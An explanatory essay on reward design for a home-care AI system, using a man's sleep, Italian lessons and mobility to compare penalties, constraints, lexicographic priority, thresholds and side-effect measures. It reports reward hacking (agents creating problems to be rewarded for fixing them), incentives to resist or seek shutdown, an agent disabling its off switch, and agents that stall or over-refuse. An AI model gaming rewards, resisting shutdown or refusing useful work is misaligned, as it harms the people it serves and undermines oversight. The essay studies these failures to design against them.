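- **A payment for the fall in drive.** The drive is 1 with noise and 0 without it, so the end of a noise earns 1 and the start of one costs 1.

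All three give the system a reason to stop a noise that is already there. They differ if the flat is quiet and the system can make noise itself, for instance by switching the old boiler on and off. Suppose it does this ten times, with one noisy step in each cycle.

| Coding | Leaving the flat quiet | Ten cycles of making and removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty while the noise lasts | 0 | −10 |
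| Payment for each removal | 0 | 10 |
| Payment for the fall in drive, undiscounted | 0 | 0 |

If the system is rewarded for each removal, its best policy is to wake the man as often as possible. This reward would be a mistake even if the system could never make noise, because it gives nothing for prevention. A system that has the boiler serviced in October loses every reward it could have earned by waiting for the boiler to bang and then stopping the noise. If the reward is the fall in drive, preventing a noise and removing it promptly are equally good without discounting, and prevention is slightly better with discounting. Only the penalty clearly favours prevention at any discount factor.

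Researchers have known about this mistake for decades. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lists it among the well-known "reward bugs" that arise when designers reward only certain states along the way. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on using language to help train agents, describes a simulated cyclist built by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in 1998, which learned to ride in circles around its destination and collect a reward on each lap. The bonus does not have to be large. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates that if an agent gets a bonus each time it moves closer to its goal and no penalty for moving away, going back and forth between two neighbouring cells can be worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

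Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves that a reward for the fall in drive rules out such unlimited gains. Since drive can't be below 0, the total reward can't exceed the starting drive, even if needs grow back during the episode. In his set-up, three needs start at 0.5 each and the drive is the sum of their squares, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 from satisfying them. When each event earned a fixed reward instead, agents exploited it in all 20 of his training runs. Capping the total does not guarantee good behaviour, though, because agents trained with the capped reward still sometimes failed at their task.

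The limit applies to the total reward, not to the reward for each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward, and stopping a noise earns 1. A system that learned only from the moments when noise stopped would not learn that making the noise had earned it −1.

Another remedy is to reward each kind of removal only once, as ELLA does with its bonus for each instruction. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus avoids repeated rewards but can still change which course of action an agent prefers. A one-time reward suits the boiler, because a proper repair lasts, and it suits a milestone in learning Italian. It doesn't suit the bar across the street, because the system has to close the window every evening and would be rewarded only the first time. Ending the reward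 after one success is a natural way to specify a positive goal, but it doesn't protect a recurring need.

### When the sign of the reward matters

Of the three codings, the penalty is the safest against noise the system makes itself. But it can have a flaw if the system can end the episode. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the boiler is banging when it starts. Each noisy step carries a penalty of 1, and removing the noise takes three steps. The system can also end the episode at once, perhaps by persuading the man to leave the flat, which stops the monitoring.

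| Course of action | Penalty only | Penalty plus 2 for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise and continue to step 10 | −3 | 17 |
| Leave the noise and continue to step 10 | −10 | 10 |
| End the episode at once | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, ending the episode is best, because its total of 0 is higher than removal's −3. Adding 2 for every step makes removal best, at 20 − 3 = 17. Removal is better than the other ten-step course by 7 in both columns, so the addition changes only how these two compare with an episode that ends early.

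Writing protective goals as penalties and positive goals as positive rewards doesn't by itself make them different kinds of goal. If every episode has the same length, a designer can make all the penalties positive by adding a constant to the reward at each step, without changing the best policy. The sign matters only when the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) states the general rule that negative rewards encourage an agent to finish early and positive ones encourage it to continue.

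*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this rule for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper defines the agent's death as the point after which it observes and does nothing. For such an agent, this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 for ever. If all its rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided some other action has value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they are all negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

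For the care system, the equivalent of death is the man switching it off. If its reward consists only of penalties, a noisy night gives it an incentive to be switched off, whereas adding 2 to the reward for every step gives it an incentive to stop him from switching it off. Both incentives are unrelated to how well he sleeps.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the danger of combining penalties with episodes that can end early. One of its examples is balancing a pole, a simple protective goal in which the agent has to keep the pole upright. If the simulation ends when the pole tips over, the agent escapes further penalties. The usual remedies are a large penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" for each step before the end.

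The size of that bonus matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 in simulated walking. A bonus of 1 worked best, because the agent rarely discovered how to walk without a bonus and neglected the other parts of its task with a bonus of 5. *ProRL* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, found the same sensitivity with positive rewards. Its model quickly learned to produce the longest paths allowed, and subtracting a constant from each reward worked only for a very narrow range of constants. In the man's flat, a large bonus for every minute of a lesson could make lessons go on indefinitely.

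The fall in drive needs no bonus here. Removing the noise earns a total of 1, while leaving it or ending the episode at once earns 0. But this coding depends on measuring the last state correctly. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when episodes can end anywhere, the potential of the final state stays in the total and can change the best policy. This is useful for a protective goal, because the final state is part of what the man cares about. It also means the total leaves out anything that happens to him afterwards.

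Another solution is to specify what happens after a task ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating tasks of different lengths as endless, with a final state where the reward is 0 forever. For Italian lessons, 0 is about right, because if the lessons stop, the man learns nothing more but keeps what he knows, at least for a while.

For his sleep, 0 is the wrong value after the system stops, because the boiler keeps banging and he still lies awake. If the designer subtracts 1 for each of the ten steps, whether or not the system is running, ending the episode gives a total reward of −10, the same as leaving the noise. Removing the noise gives −3, which makes it the best choice without any bonus. A single reward function can handle both goals, but the designer has to know that the man keeps losing sleep after the system stops, while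 his Italian only stops improving.

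## Separate treatment: constraints, thresholds and priorities

In a single reward function, a large enough gain on one goal can outweigh a loss on another. A squared penalty makes each further hour of lost sleep count more than the last, but enough Italian can still outweigh it. This is the main objection to treating the two kinds of goal alike. A designer can only guess what an hour of lessons is worth, and if the guess is too high, the man loses sleep. A rule that he must sleep at least 7 hours doesn't depend on the guess.

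### A limit on lost sleep

Reinforcement learning researchers usually write such a rule as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds costs, which the agent counts separately from its rewards. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the agent looks for the policy π that solves

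maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit on that cost.

Suppose the man sleeps 8 hours if he has no evening lesson. He has four hours free, and each hour of lessons is worth 3 but shortens his sleep by half an hour. The designer sets a floor of 7 hours of sleep, half an hour below his setpoint, so the lessons may shorten his sleep by at most one hour. With *h* hours of lessons, the reward is 3*h* and the cost is *h*/2 hours of sleep, so *h* can be at most 2. The system gives him two hours of lessons, worth 6, and he sleeps 7 hours.

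A linear sum can't reproduce this choice. If each lost hour of sleep has a weight of λ, the total is 3*h* − λ*h*/2, or *h*(3 − λ/2). When λ is below 6, every hour of lessons adds to the total, so the system fills all four hours and he sleeps for 6. When λ is above 6, every hour subtracts from the total, so he gets no lesson at all. When λ is exactly 6, the total is 0 for any number of hours, so two hours scores no better than one or four.

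A squared penalty can produce a middle value. With a setpoint of 7.5 hours and a weight of 6, the total 3*h* − 6(*h*/2 − 0.5)² is highest at two hours of lessons, the same number as under the constraint. But if the man grows keener on Italian and the value of an hour doubles to 6, the total is highest at three hours and his sleep drops to 6.5, while the constraint still limits him to two hours of lessons.

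### From a limit to a price

Most algorithms for constrained problems turn the limit into a price anyway. They use a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is the same λ as above, and look for the solution of

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a version in which the agent quickly learns the best policy for the current multiplier, while the algorithm slowly raises the multiplier until the policy respects the limit. Once learning has settled, the multiplier measures how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of protection. In the man's case it is 6, because lowering the floor by one hour would leave room for two more hours of lessons, worth 3 each.

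According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the approach is guaranteed to reach the best policy with unlimited data because constrained processes have no *duality gap*, meaning that the best total under the limit equals the best total under the right penalty. In the example, both totals are 6. But the equality applies only to totals, and a penalty of 6 still gives the system no reason to stop at two hours.

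Suppose the system starts the price at 0.5 and changes it every night by the hours of sleep lost minus the limit. On each of the first six nights, the system gives four hours of lessons, the man loses two hours of sleep, and the price rises by 1. When the price reaches 6.5, the system gives no lesson, so the price falls to 5.5 and the next evening he has four hours again. From then on he sleeps 6 and 8 hours on alternate nights. He averages exactly 7 hours, so the limit holds, but on half the nights he sleeps an hour less than the floor.

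This problem comes from the standard definition, which limits the *expected* cost, rather than from the algorithm. Flipping a coin each evening between four hours of lessons and none has the same expected reward and expected cost as two hours every evening. A designer who wants the limit to hold every night has to apply it to each night separately. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also keeps adjusting its penalty coefficients, raising them when the accumulated reward is below a target and lowering them when it is above. For sleep, it matters how many nights the system accumulates reward over.

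A penalty that adjusts itself can stay high after a threat has passed, because it accumulates past shortfalls. Suppose the boiler cuts the man's sleep to 6.5 hours even without a lesson. No choice of lessons satisfies the limit, so the penalty rises by 0.5 a night, from 6.5 to 21.5 after a month. When the technician has repaired the boiler and the man sleeps 8 hours again, the penalty falls by only 1 a night, so he gets no Italian for more than two weeks although nothing threatens his sleep. Control engineers call this fault *integral windup* and usually prevent it by capping the accumulated error.

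Positive goals can also be modelled as constraints. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) reverses the usual roles by setting a lower bound on task success and then minimising cost. In the flat, the equivalent would be "conversational Italian by June, with as little lost sleep as possible". The positive goal becomes the constraint, and his sleep can be traded off to meet it.

### Priority without a price

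A stricter approach is *lexicographic priority*, in which the system compares two plans by the man's sleep first and considers his Italian only if the plans are exactly equal on sleep. No improvement in his Italian can then make up for any loss of sleep.

If sleep can take any value in a range, no single utility function represents this ranking. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a utility function *u* does represent it. For every amount of sleep *s*, a night with a lesson must have a higher utility than a night without one, so there is a gap between *u*(*s*, no lesson) and *u*(*s*, lesson).
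2. Any extra sleep outweighs a lesson, so the whole gap for a longer night lies above the whole gap for a shorter one. No two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each amount of sleep has a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can put all fractions in one endless list, but they can't do the same with all the numbers between 6 and 8. There are too few fractions, so *u* can't exist.

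*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the impossibility to one assumption of expected utility theory, *continuity*. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy the other assumptions but not continuity still maximises expected utility, but its utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares two lists by their first numbers and moves to the next numbers only if those are equal.

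Constrained processes depart further from the theory because they also violate *independence*, the assumption that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. For example, one hour of lessons leaves 7.5 hours of sleep, and four hours leave 6. If sleep must average at least 7 hours, the system has to choose one hour. But if each option is mixed with an even chance of no lesson, the four-hour gamble averages 7 hours of sleep and meets the limit. The system then prefers it, because its expected reward is 6 and the one-hour gamble's is 1.5. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that this is why the best policy in a constrained process may have to act at random and may depend on where the agent starts, two problems that lexicographic agents avoid.

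Lexicographic priority, in which one goal always takes precedence over another, is the strongest sense in which protective and positive goals could differ in kind. A limit can be translated into a penalty with a corresponding weight, and a squared deviation is already a number, but no penalty weight can reproduce an absolute priority.

The result is weaker in practice because a sleep tracker records whole minutes. An evening of lessons is worth at most 12, so a designer who subtracts 13 for each lost minute gets the same ranking from a single number. This method fails when plans differ in risk, since probabilities can be arbitrarily small. If a fall on an icy street carries a penalty of a million, a one-in-a-million chance of a fall lowers a plan's expected score by 1, and an Italian class worth 3 outweighs it. A larger penalty only lowers the probability at which this happens. To rule it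 out, Shakerinava and colleagues use an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative.

Few protective goals deserve absolute priority. A system that applied the axiom to falls would never support a trip to class in winter, and a system that put sleep first would never offer an evening lesson, since every lesson takes away some sleep. People don't rank their needs this way. The man would happily lose an hour of sleep to a visit from his daughter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where trade-offs are unacceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice. One of their examples gives priority to a positive goal, with the agent trying first to achieve it and then to do so quickly. The designer therefore decides whether a goal gets absolute priority, since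 the definition of a protective goal doesn't require it.

### Thresholds and agents that stall

*Thresholded* lexicographic methods keep the ranking of objectives but count the higher one only up to a threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual formula, min(τ, Q), where Q is the value the agent expects from an action and τ is the minimum that value should reach. If τ is 7 hours of sleep, plans with no lesson, a one-hour lesson and a two-hour lesson all score 7. The system then chooses the two-hour lesson because it provides the most Italian.

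An alternative replaces the fixed threshold with *slack*, the amount by which the higher objective may fall below its best attainable value. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm of this kind by Kyle Wray and others. On an ordinary night, a slack of one hour has the same effect as a floor of 7 hours, but the two differ when the boiler has already reduced the man's sleep.

| Method | Lesson hours, ordinary night | After the boiler cuts sleep to 6.5 hours | Ordinary night, lessons worth twice as much |
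|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum, price 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Linear sum, price 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Squared penalty, weight 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Nightly constraint, at least 7 hours | 2 | no permitted choice | 2 |
| Strict priority for sleep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 7 hours | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slack of 1 hour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The threshold does best in this small example. It protects the floor when lessons become more valuable, and it still gives an answer when the floor can't be reached. Slack is unsuitable for a protective goal because it allows the same loss even after a bad night, which leaves him with 5.5 hours.

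Agents can have trouble learning with a threshold, even though the arithmetic is simple. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tried several selection rules based on lexicographic ordering, with the agent's task and its effect on the surroundings as separate objectives. Sometimes an agent stopped doing anything useful during learning, because standing still ranked highest once every action that would finish the task carried too high a risk of crossing the safety threshold.

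Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy value estimates cause trouble for such rules. This could happen in the flat, where two hours of lessons leave exactly 7 hours of sleep. An estimate of 6.98 would rank that plan below one hour of lessons.

Most reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the equation doesn't apply to these methods, so they are heuristics without guarantees and may not even reach the goal state. For instance, if the man is allowed to lose at most four hours of sleep a week, whether tonight's lesson is acceptable depends on how much he has already lost, which the present state of the flat doesn't include. Adding the running total to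 the state helps, but it gives the agent many more states to learn about.

Strict priority seems easier in this respect. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) proved that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that an agent that always takes the lexicographically best action in its current state is optimal from every starting point. The threshold makes the priority workable in practice, but it also causes much of the mathematical difficulty.

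### Loss-averse curves against thresholds

A threshold creates an abrupt change at 7 hours, where sleep goes from being the only thing that counts to having no further value. A smooth curve that falls steeply for losses and rises slowly for gains could protect the man without this abrupt change.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe low-impact agents as having two objectives, a primary one for the task and a safety one for leaving unrelated things alone. They also compared several loss-averse curves with the thresholded method. Each curve transforms an objective's value X before the agent adds the objectives.

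| Curve | Formula | X = −3 | X = −1 | X = 1 | X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss aversion (ELA) | 1 − e^(−X) | −19.1 | −1.7 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) | 1 − e^(−X) for losses, ln(1 + X) for gains | −19.1 | −1.7 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) | 1 + X − e^(−X) | −22.1 | −2.7 | 1.63 | 3.95 |

A fourth method, squared error based alignment (SEBA), leaves the task objective unchanged and applies a squared penalty to the safety objective. The other three treat all objectives alike, so comparing them with the threshold also tests whether safety needs separate formal treatment.

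The researchers used four small grid worlds, each with a task reward, a safety reward and a hidden score that the agent never saw:

- **Bottles.** The agent carries two bottles along a corridor, with a 10% risk of dropping one on each tile in between. In one version they break, and in the other the agent can pick them up again. The hidden score falls by 50 for every bottle left on the floor.
- **Doors.** The agent can take a ten-move detour, go through the doors in six moves and leave them open, or close them behind it in eight.
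- **Box.** A box blocks the way. The quick route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and a longer route leaves it movable.

Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every condition 100 times. The table gives average hidden scores for the best curve, the plain sum and the threshold.

| World | SFELLA, during learning | Sum, during learning | Threshold, during learning | SFELLA, after learning | Sum, after learning | Threshold, after learning |
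|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 27.42 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.70 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 |
| Box | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 | 4.36 | −4.00 | 40.00 |

SFELLA did better than the thresholded agent during learning in three of the four worlds. Its largest advantage was with breakable bottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stalled because, when holding two bottles, it could neither put one down nor risk walking on. In some runs its task score stayed flat from about episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. To test whether smoothness explained SFELLA's advantage, the researchers rounded its safety values before applying the curve. The score fell as the rounding became coarser, from 6.61 when rounding to the nearest 0.01 to 4.08 for the nearest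 1 and 1.39 for the nearest 100.

In the box world, SFELLA's smooth curve usually failed to protect the box even after learning, while the thresholded agent reached 40. This difference could suggest that protection needs a separate role, but it depended on the scale of the safety reward. SFELLA also reached 40 when the researchers multiplied that reward by 10, and the thresholded agent fell to −4 when they divided it by 100. Both methods therefore need the right scale, and the researchers found only mixed support for their prediction that smooth curves would cope better with changes of scale.

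SEBA did about as badly as the plain sum in the box and doors worlds because the safety reward there measured *changes* in damage, which made the reward for a repair positive. SEBA squares the reward, and +1 and −1 have the same square, so an expected repair counted against the agent as much as expected damage. A squared penalty needs to be applied to the size of the deviation, because applying it to the change in deviation punishes restoration.

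A last experiment resembles the man's situation more closely. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink, each of which ran down while it collected the other. It could also collect gold, which never ran down. An agent using the plain sum, tested without gold, stayed with one resource to avoid moving, while agents using ELA and SFELLA kept the two in balance. When a visit to the gold tile became worth 16 times as much as a visit for food, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there, compared with 40 for an agent using a curve equivalent to ELA, and gave up a little food and drink to do so. ELA never gives any gain a value above 1, so an agent that uses it protects its supplies and has little incentive to pursue anything else. The shape of the curve above zero therefore matters as much as its steepness below zero for a system that should also teach Italian.

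### A veto for every objective

Smith has worried that steep curves give an effective veto to whichever objective an action would harm most, and that a system with many objectives would end up spending its effort on avoiding downsides.

Under SFELLA, a loss of 5 on one objective counts as 1 − e⁵, or about −147, and a gain of 5 on another counts as ln 6, or about 1.8, so it takes 83 such gains to outweigh the one loss. Suppose also that each action has a 5% chance of badly harming each objective, independently of the rest. With three objectives, 86% of actions avoid a veto. With twenty the share is 36%, and with sixty it is below 5%. Hard limits on every objective would have the same effect.

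Real objectives are not independent, and some vetoes are welcome, such as one against a lesson that would leave the man in a freezing flat. But if a designer adds goals for the man's diet, savings and privacy and the neighbours' peace, the system may be unable to call a technician, because the visit would cost money, tire him and let a stranger in. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas suggest that an agent ask a human mentor when its steep curves rule out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. The agent need not ask if both methods agree, even on doing nothing.

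### Filter first, weigh afterwards

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a similar arrangement for AI assistants. They separate hard constraints, such as privacy, consent and severe safety risks, from soft preferences, such as helpfulness and style. The system then decides in this order:

1. It works out which objectives and constraints apply in the present situation.
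2. It discards every action that breaks an active constraint.
3. Among the rest, it chooses the action that best serves the soft preferences.
4. If nothing remains, or if it can't tell whether a constraint holds, it asks for clarification, refuses, admits its uncertainty, asks for confirmation or passes the decision to a person.

Zhou and colleagues support the filter with a simple argument. Suppose a late lesson and an early night each receive the same scores on two evenings, but on one of them the man has a hospital appointment the next morning, which activates a limit on lost sleep. Any weighted sum ranks the two options the same way on both evenings, so no choice of weights gives the correct ranking each time. They acknowledge that the problem disappears once the scores include the appointment. The argument therefore shows that the system needs information about the appointment, which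 is a much weaker conclusion than the result about lexicographic priority, where adding information does not solve the problem.

The fourth step works well for an assistant that answers questions, but in the flat, refusing to act on a frosty night would leave the man cold. Doing nothing has to pass the filter like any other action. If no option passes, the system still needs a way to choose the least bad one while it waits for the daughter to answer the telephone. With a threshold, the system can rank plans by how close they come to the floor.

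The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge its main risk: constraints that are too broad make a system refuse harmless requests and restrict the person it serves, while constraints that are too narrow fail to apply when that person needs them. They suggest testing for both problems with pairs of cases that look alike but call for different actions, and counting needless refusals as well as violations.

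### Limits that harden

Pihlakas favours soft constraints, which fall between an ordinary trade-off and a prohibition. An agent may bend one a little for a large benefit, but the further it bends the constraint, the larger the benefit needed to bend it more. The squared penalty in the lesson example works this way. With a weight of 6, its slope is 12 times the shortfall, so each further bit of lost sleep adds a larger penalty than the last.

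| Hours of sleep | Shortfall from 7.5 | Price of a further hour, at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 18 |

At 7 hours of sleep, the marginal penalty is 6, the same as the multiplier for a hard floor at 7 hours. The two methods give the same result when a lesson hour is worth 3, but different results when its value changes. The soft version lets him stay up for an unusually good evening, which he would probably want. It also lets a system that has overestimated the value of Italian keep him up every evening. At a value of 9 an hour, the system would accept 6 hours of sleep.

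The soft limit becomes stricter as the shortfall deepens but, like any squared penalty, ignores how long it lasts. A multiplier that the system adjusts every night instead keeps rising for as long as the shortfall continues. A designer could add a slowly rising multiplier term to the squared penalty and cap it, so that a month of boiler trouble doesn't cancel the Italian lessons for weeks afterwards. The designer could also keep a hard floor for the few losses that no Italian lesson could justify.

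## Which existing state is protected

A floor of 7 hours of sleep works because somebody chose the number. No designer has specified that the man's letters should stay private, that his teapot should stay whole or that he should still be able to climb the stairs next year, and the same is true of most of what he has. One shortcut is to tell the system to leave things as they are. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the reasoning for this in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so avoiding large changes is a rough way to respect wishes that nobody has written down.

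The instruction is incomplete, however. Suppose the man's mobility is 10 today on a scale from 0 to 10. Without help it will fall to 7 within a year, because he is getting older and sits too much. If the system leads him through physiotherapy exercises every morning, it will fall to only 9. It isn't obvious whether leading the exercises or leaving him alone counts as keeping things as they are.

Pihlakas's phrase for negative goals, "not changing the existing state", fits two different goals here. Under non-interference, the system itself should not change his mobility, so the exercises violate the goal because he ends the year at 9 instead of 7. Under guardianship, his mobility should not change, whatever the cause, so skipping the exercises violates the goal.

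### Three baselines

Researchers met this ambiguity while studying *side effects*, the changes an agent makes that its task didn't call for, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the task reward:

R(s) = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here *s* is the present state, *b* is the baseline, *d* measures the distance between them and λ is a weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

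- **Starting state.** The state of the world when the agent began its work.
- **Inaction.** The state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its *last* action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

For the man's mobility after a year, the first two give opposite advice.

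| Baseline | Mobility in the baseline | Penalty for helping (he is at 9) | Penalty for not helping (he is at 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Inaction | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Inaction, counting only losses | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A starting-state baseline gives the system a reason to prevent changes to that state, whatever their cause, while an inaction baseline gives it a reason not to interfere. If only losses relative to inaction are penalized, the system can help without penalty, but any reason to help has to come from the task reward.

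The stepwise baseline compares each month of exercises with skipping that month. If his mobility changes steadily, each month of exercises makes a difference of 1/6 of a point, so the penalties over the year add up to 2. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the gap grows by 1/6 each month and reaches 2 after twelve months. If the designer applies the penalty every month, the total is 13, because the effect of January's exercises is penalised again every month until December.

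The starting state can be measured, but the other two baselines have to be predicted. If the man does the exercises, nobody will observe the 7. A system that wrongly predicts 8 will calculate a penalty of 1 for helping, and no later measurement can correct the error.

Counting only losses has a further problem when the prediction is an average, because some people's gains can hide other people's losses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm as how much worse each person does under the action that is better on average than they would have done under the alternative. Suppose that out of ten men like this one, nine end the year at 9 with exercises, but one injures his knee and ends at 5. The average is 8.6, so comparing it with the 7 they would have had under the alternative shows no loss. But the injured man ends 2 points lower, so the harm rate is 10% and the expected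 harm is 0.2 points per man.

### Measuring change without a list

Mobility has a convenient scale, but a penalty on side effects should also cover the teapot, which nobody thought to measure. *Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, therefore counts the states an agent can no longer reach:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. R is 1 if the agent is already at *x* and 0 if it can't get there. If the shortest route takes N steps and nothing happens by chance, R is γᴺ, where γ is at most 1.

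Suppose a room has two vases, each either whole or broken, and the agent can reach every state from the baseline. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes the half of all states in which it is whole unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both makes three quarters of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Under that measure, breaking the first vase already incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent then has no reason to spare the second.

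When γ is 1, relative reachability adds no penalty for changes the agent could still undo. If the system could restore the man's mobility later, letting it decline first would add no penalty, even though he would have spent the year struggling on the stairs. A γ below 1 adds a penalty for the time recovery would take.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

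Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best discounted total the agent could still earn on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ is doing nothing. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the auxiliary goals' values after doing nothing. If two auxiliary goals are worth 8 and 4 after doing nothing, and 6 and 5 after some action, the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 12. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 3/12, or about 0.17, of reward for taking the action. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their tests five were enough to prevent a side effect, because an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others.

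The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also get in the way of desirable ones, such as the man's exercises. A designer could avoid the conflict by penalising only losses in the man's mobility but both gains and losses in the system's own power to act.

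### What the gridworlds showed

Both groups tested their penalties in small grid worlds. In one from the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal square. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. In another, the agent receives a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, agents neither took the sushi off the belt nor put the vase back.

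Turner and colleagues removed one design choice at a time from AUP and ran the resulting agents in five worlds.

| Agent | Crate stays out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP (stepwise baseline) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
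| AUP with inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

These results show that the baseline can change an agent's behaviour even when the measure of change stays the same. They are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a real flat, because the agents in the table planned with perfect models of their surroundings, and a version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later applied AUP, with a single auxiliary goal, to SafeLife, a game with large, randomly generated levels in which small disturbances can spread.

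*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) revises the method for overseeing language-model agents. The revised method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and lets the designer choose the baseline action. It also adjusts the penalty weight λ after each outcome, and the paper includes a proof that this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target. The proof relies on a high enough λ making the agent take the baseline action every time, so the method protects people only if that action is safe.

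### Interference, and people who should change

*Interference* means stopping changes that other people make or want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for whether an agent has a reason to do this. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some course of action scores better than the default (such as doing nothing) when the task reward is set to zero and only the penalty or bonus for side effects remains.

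Their first design failed the test. It rewarded an agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, and since some of those tasks involved the sushi, the agent took the dish away from the diner. They then capped the reward for each future task at the level the agent would have had by default. The diner would have eaten the sushi by default, so the agent lost no reward by leaving it alone.

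The care system's exercises fail the same test. Without any task reward, the system would lead them, because the starting-state penalty is 1 for leading them and 3 for doing nothing. By this definition, guardianship is interference whenever the protected state would otherwise decline. Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they don't count these as side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. That view is reasonable for a robot hired to carry boxes, but it would not excuse a carer who let the man's legs waste away.

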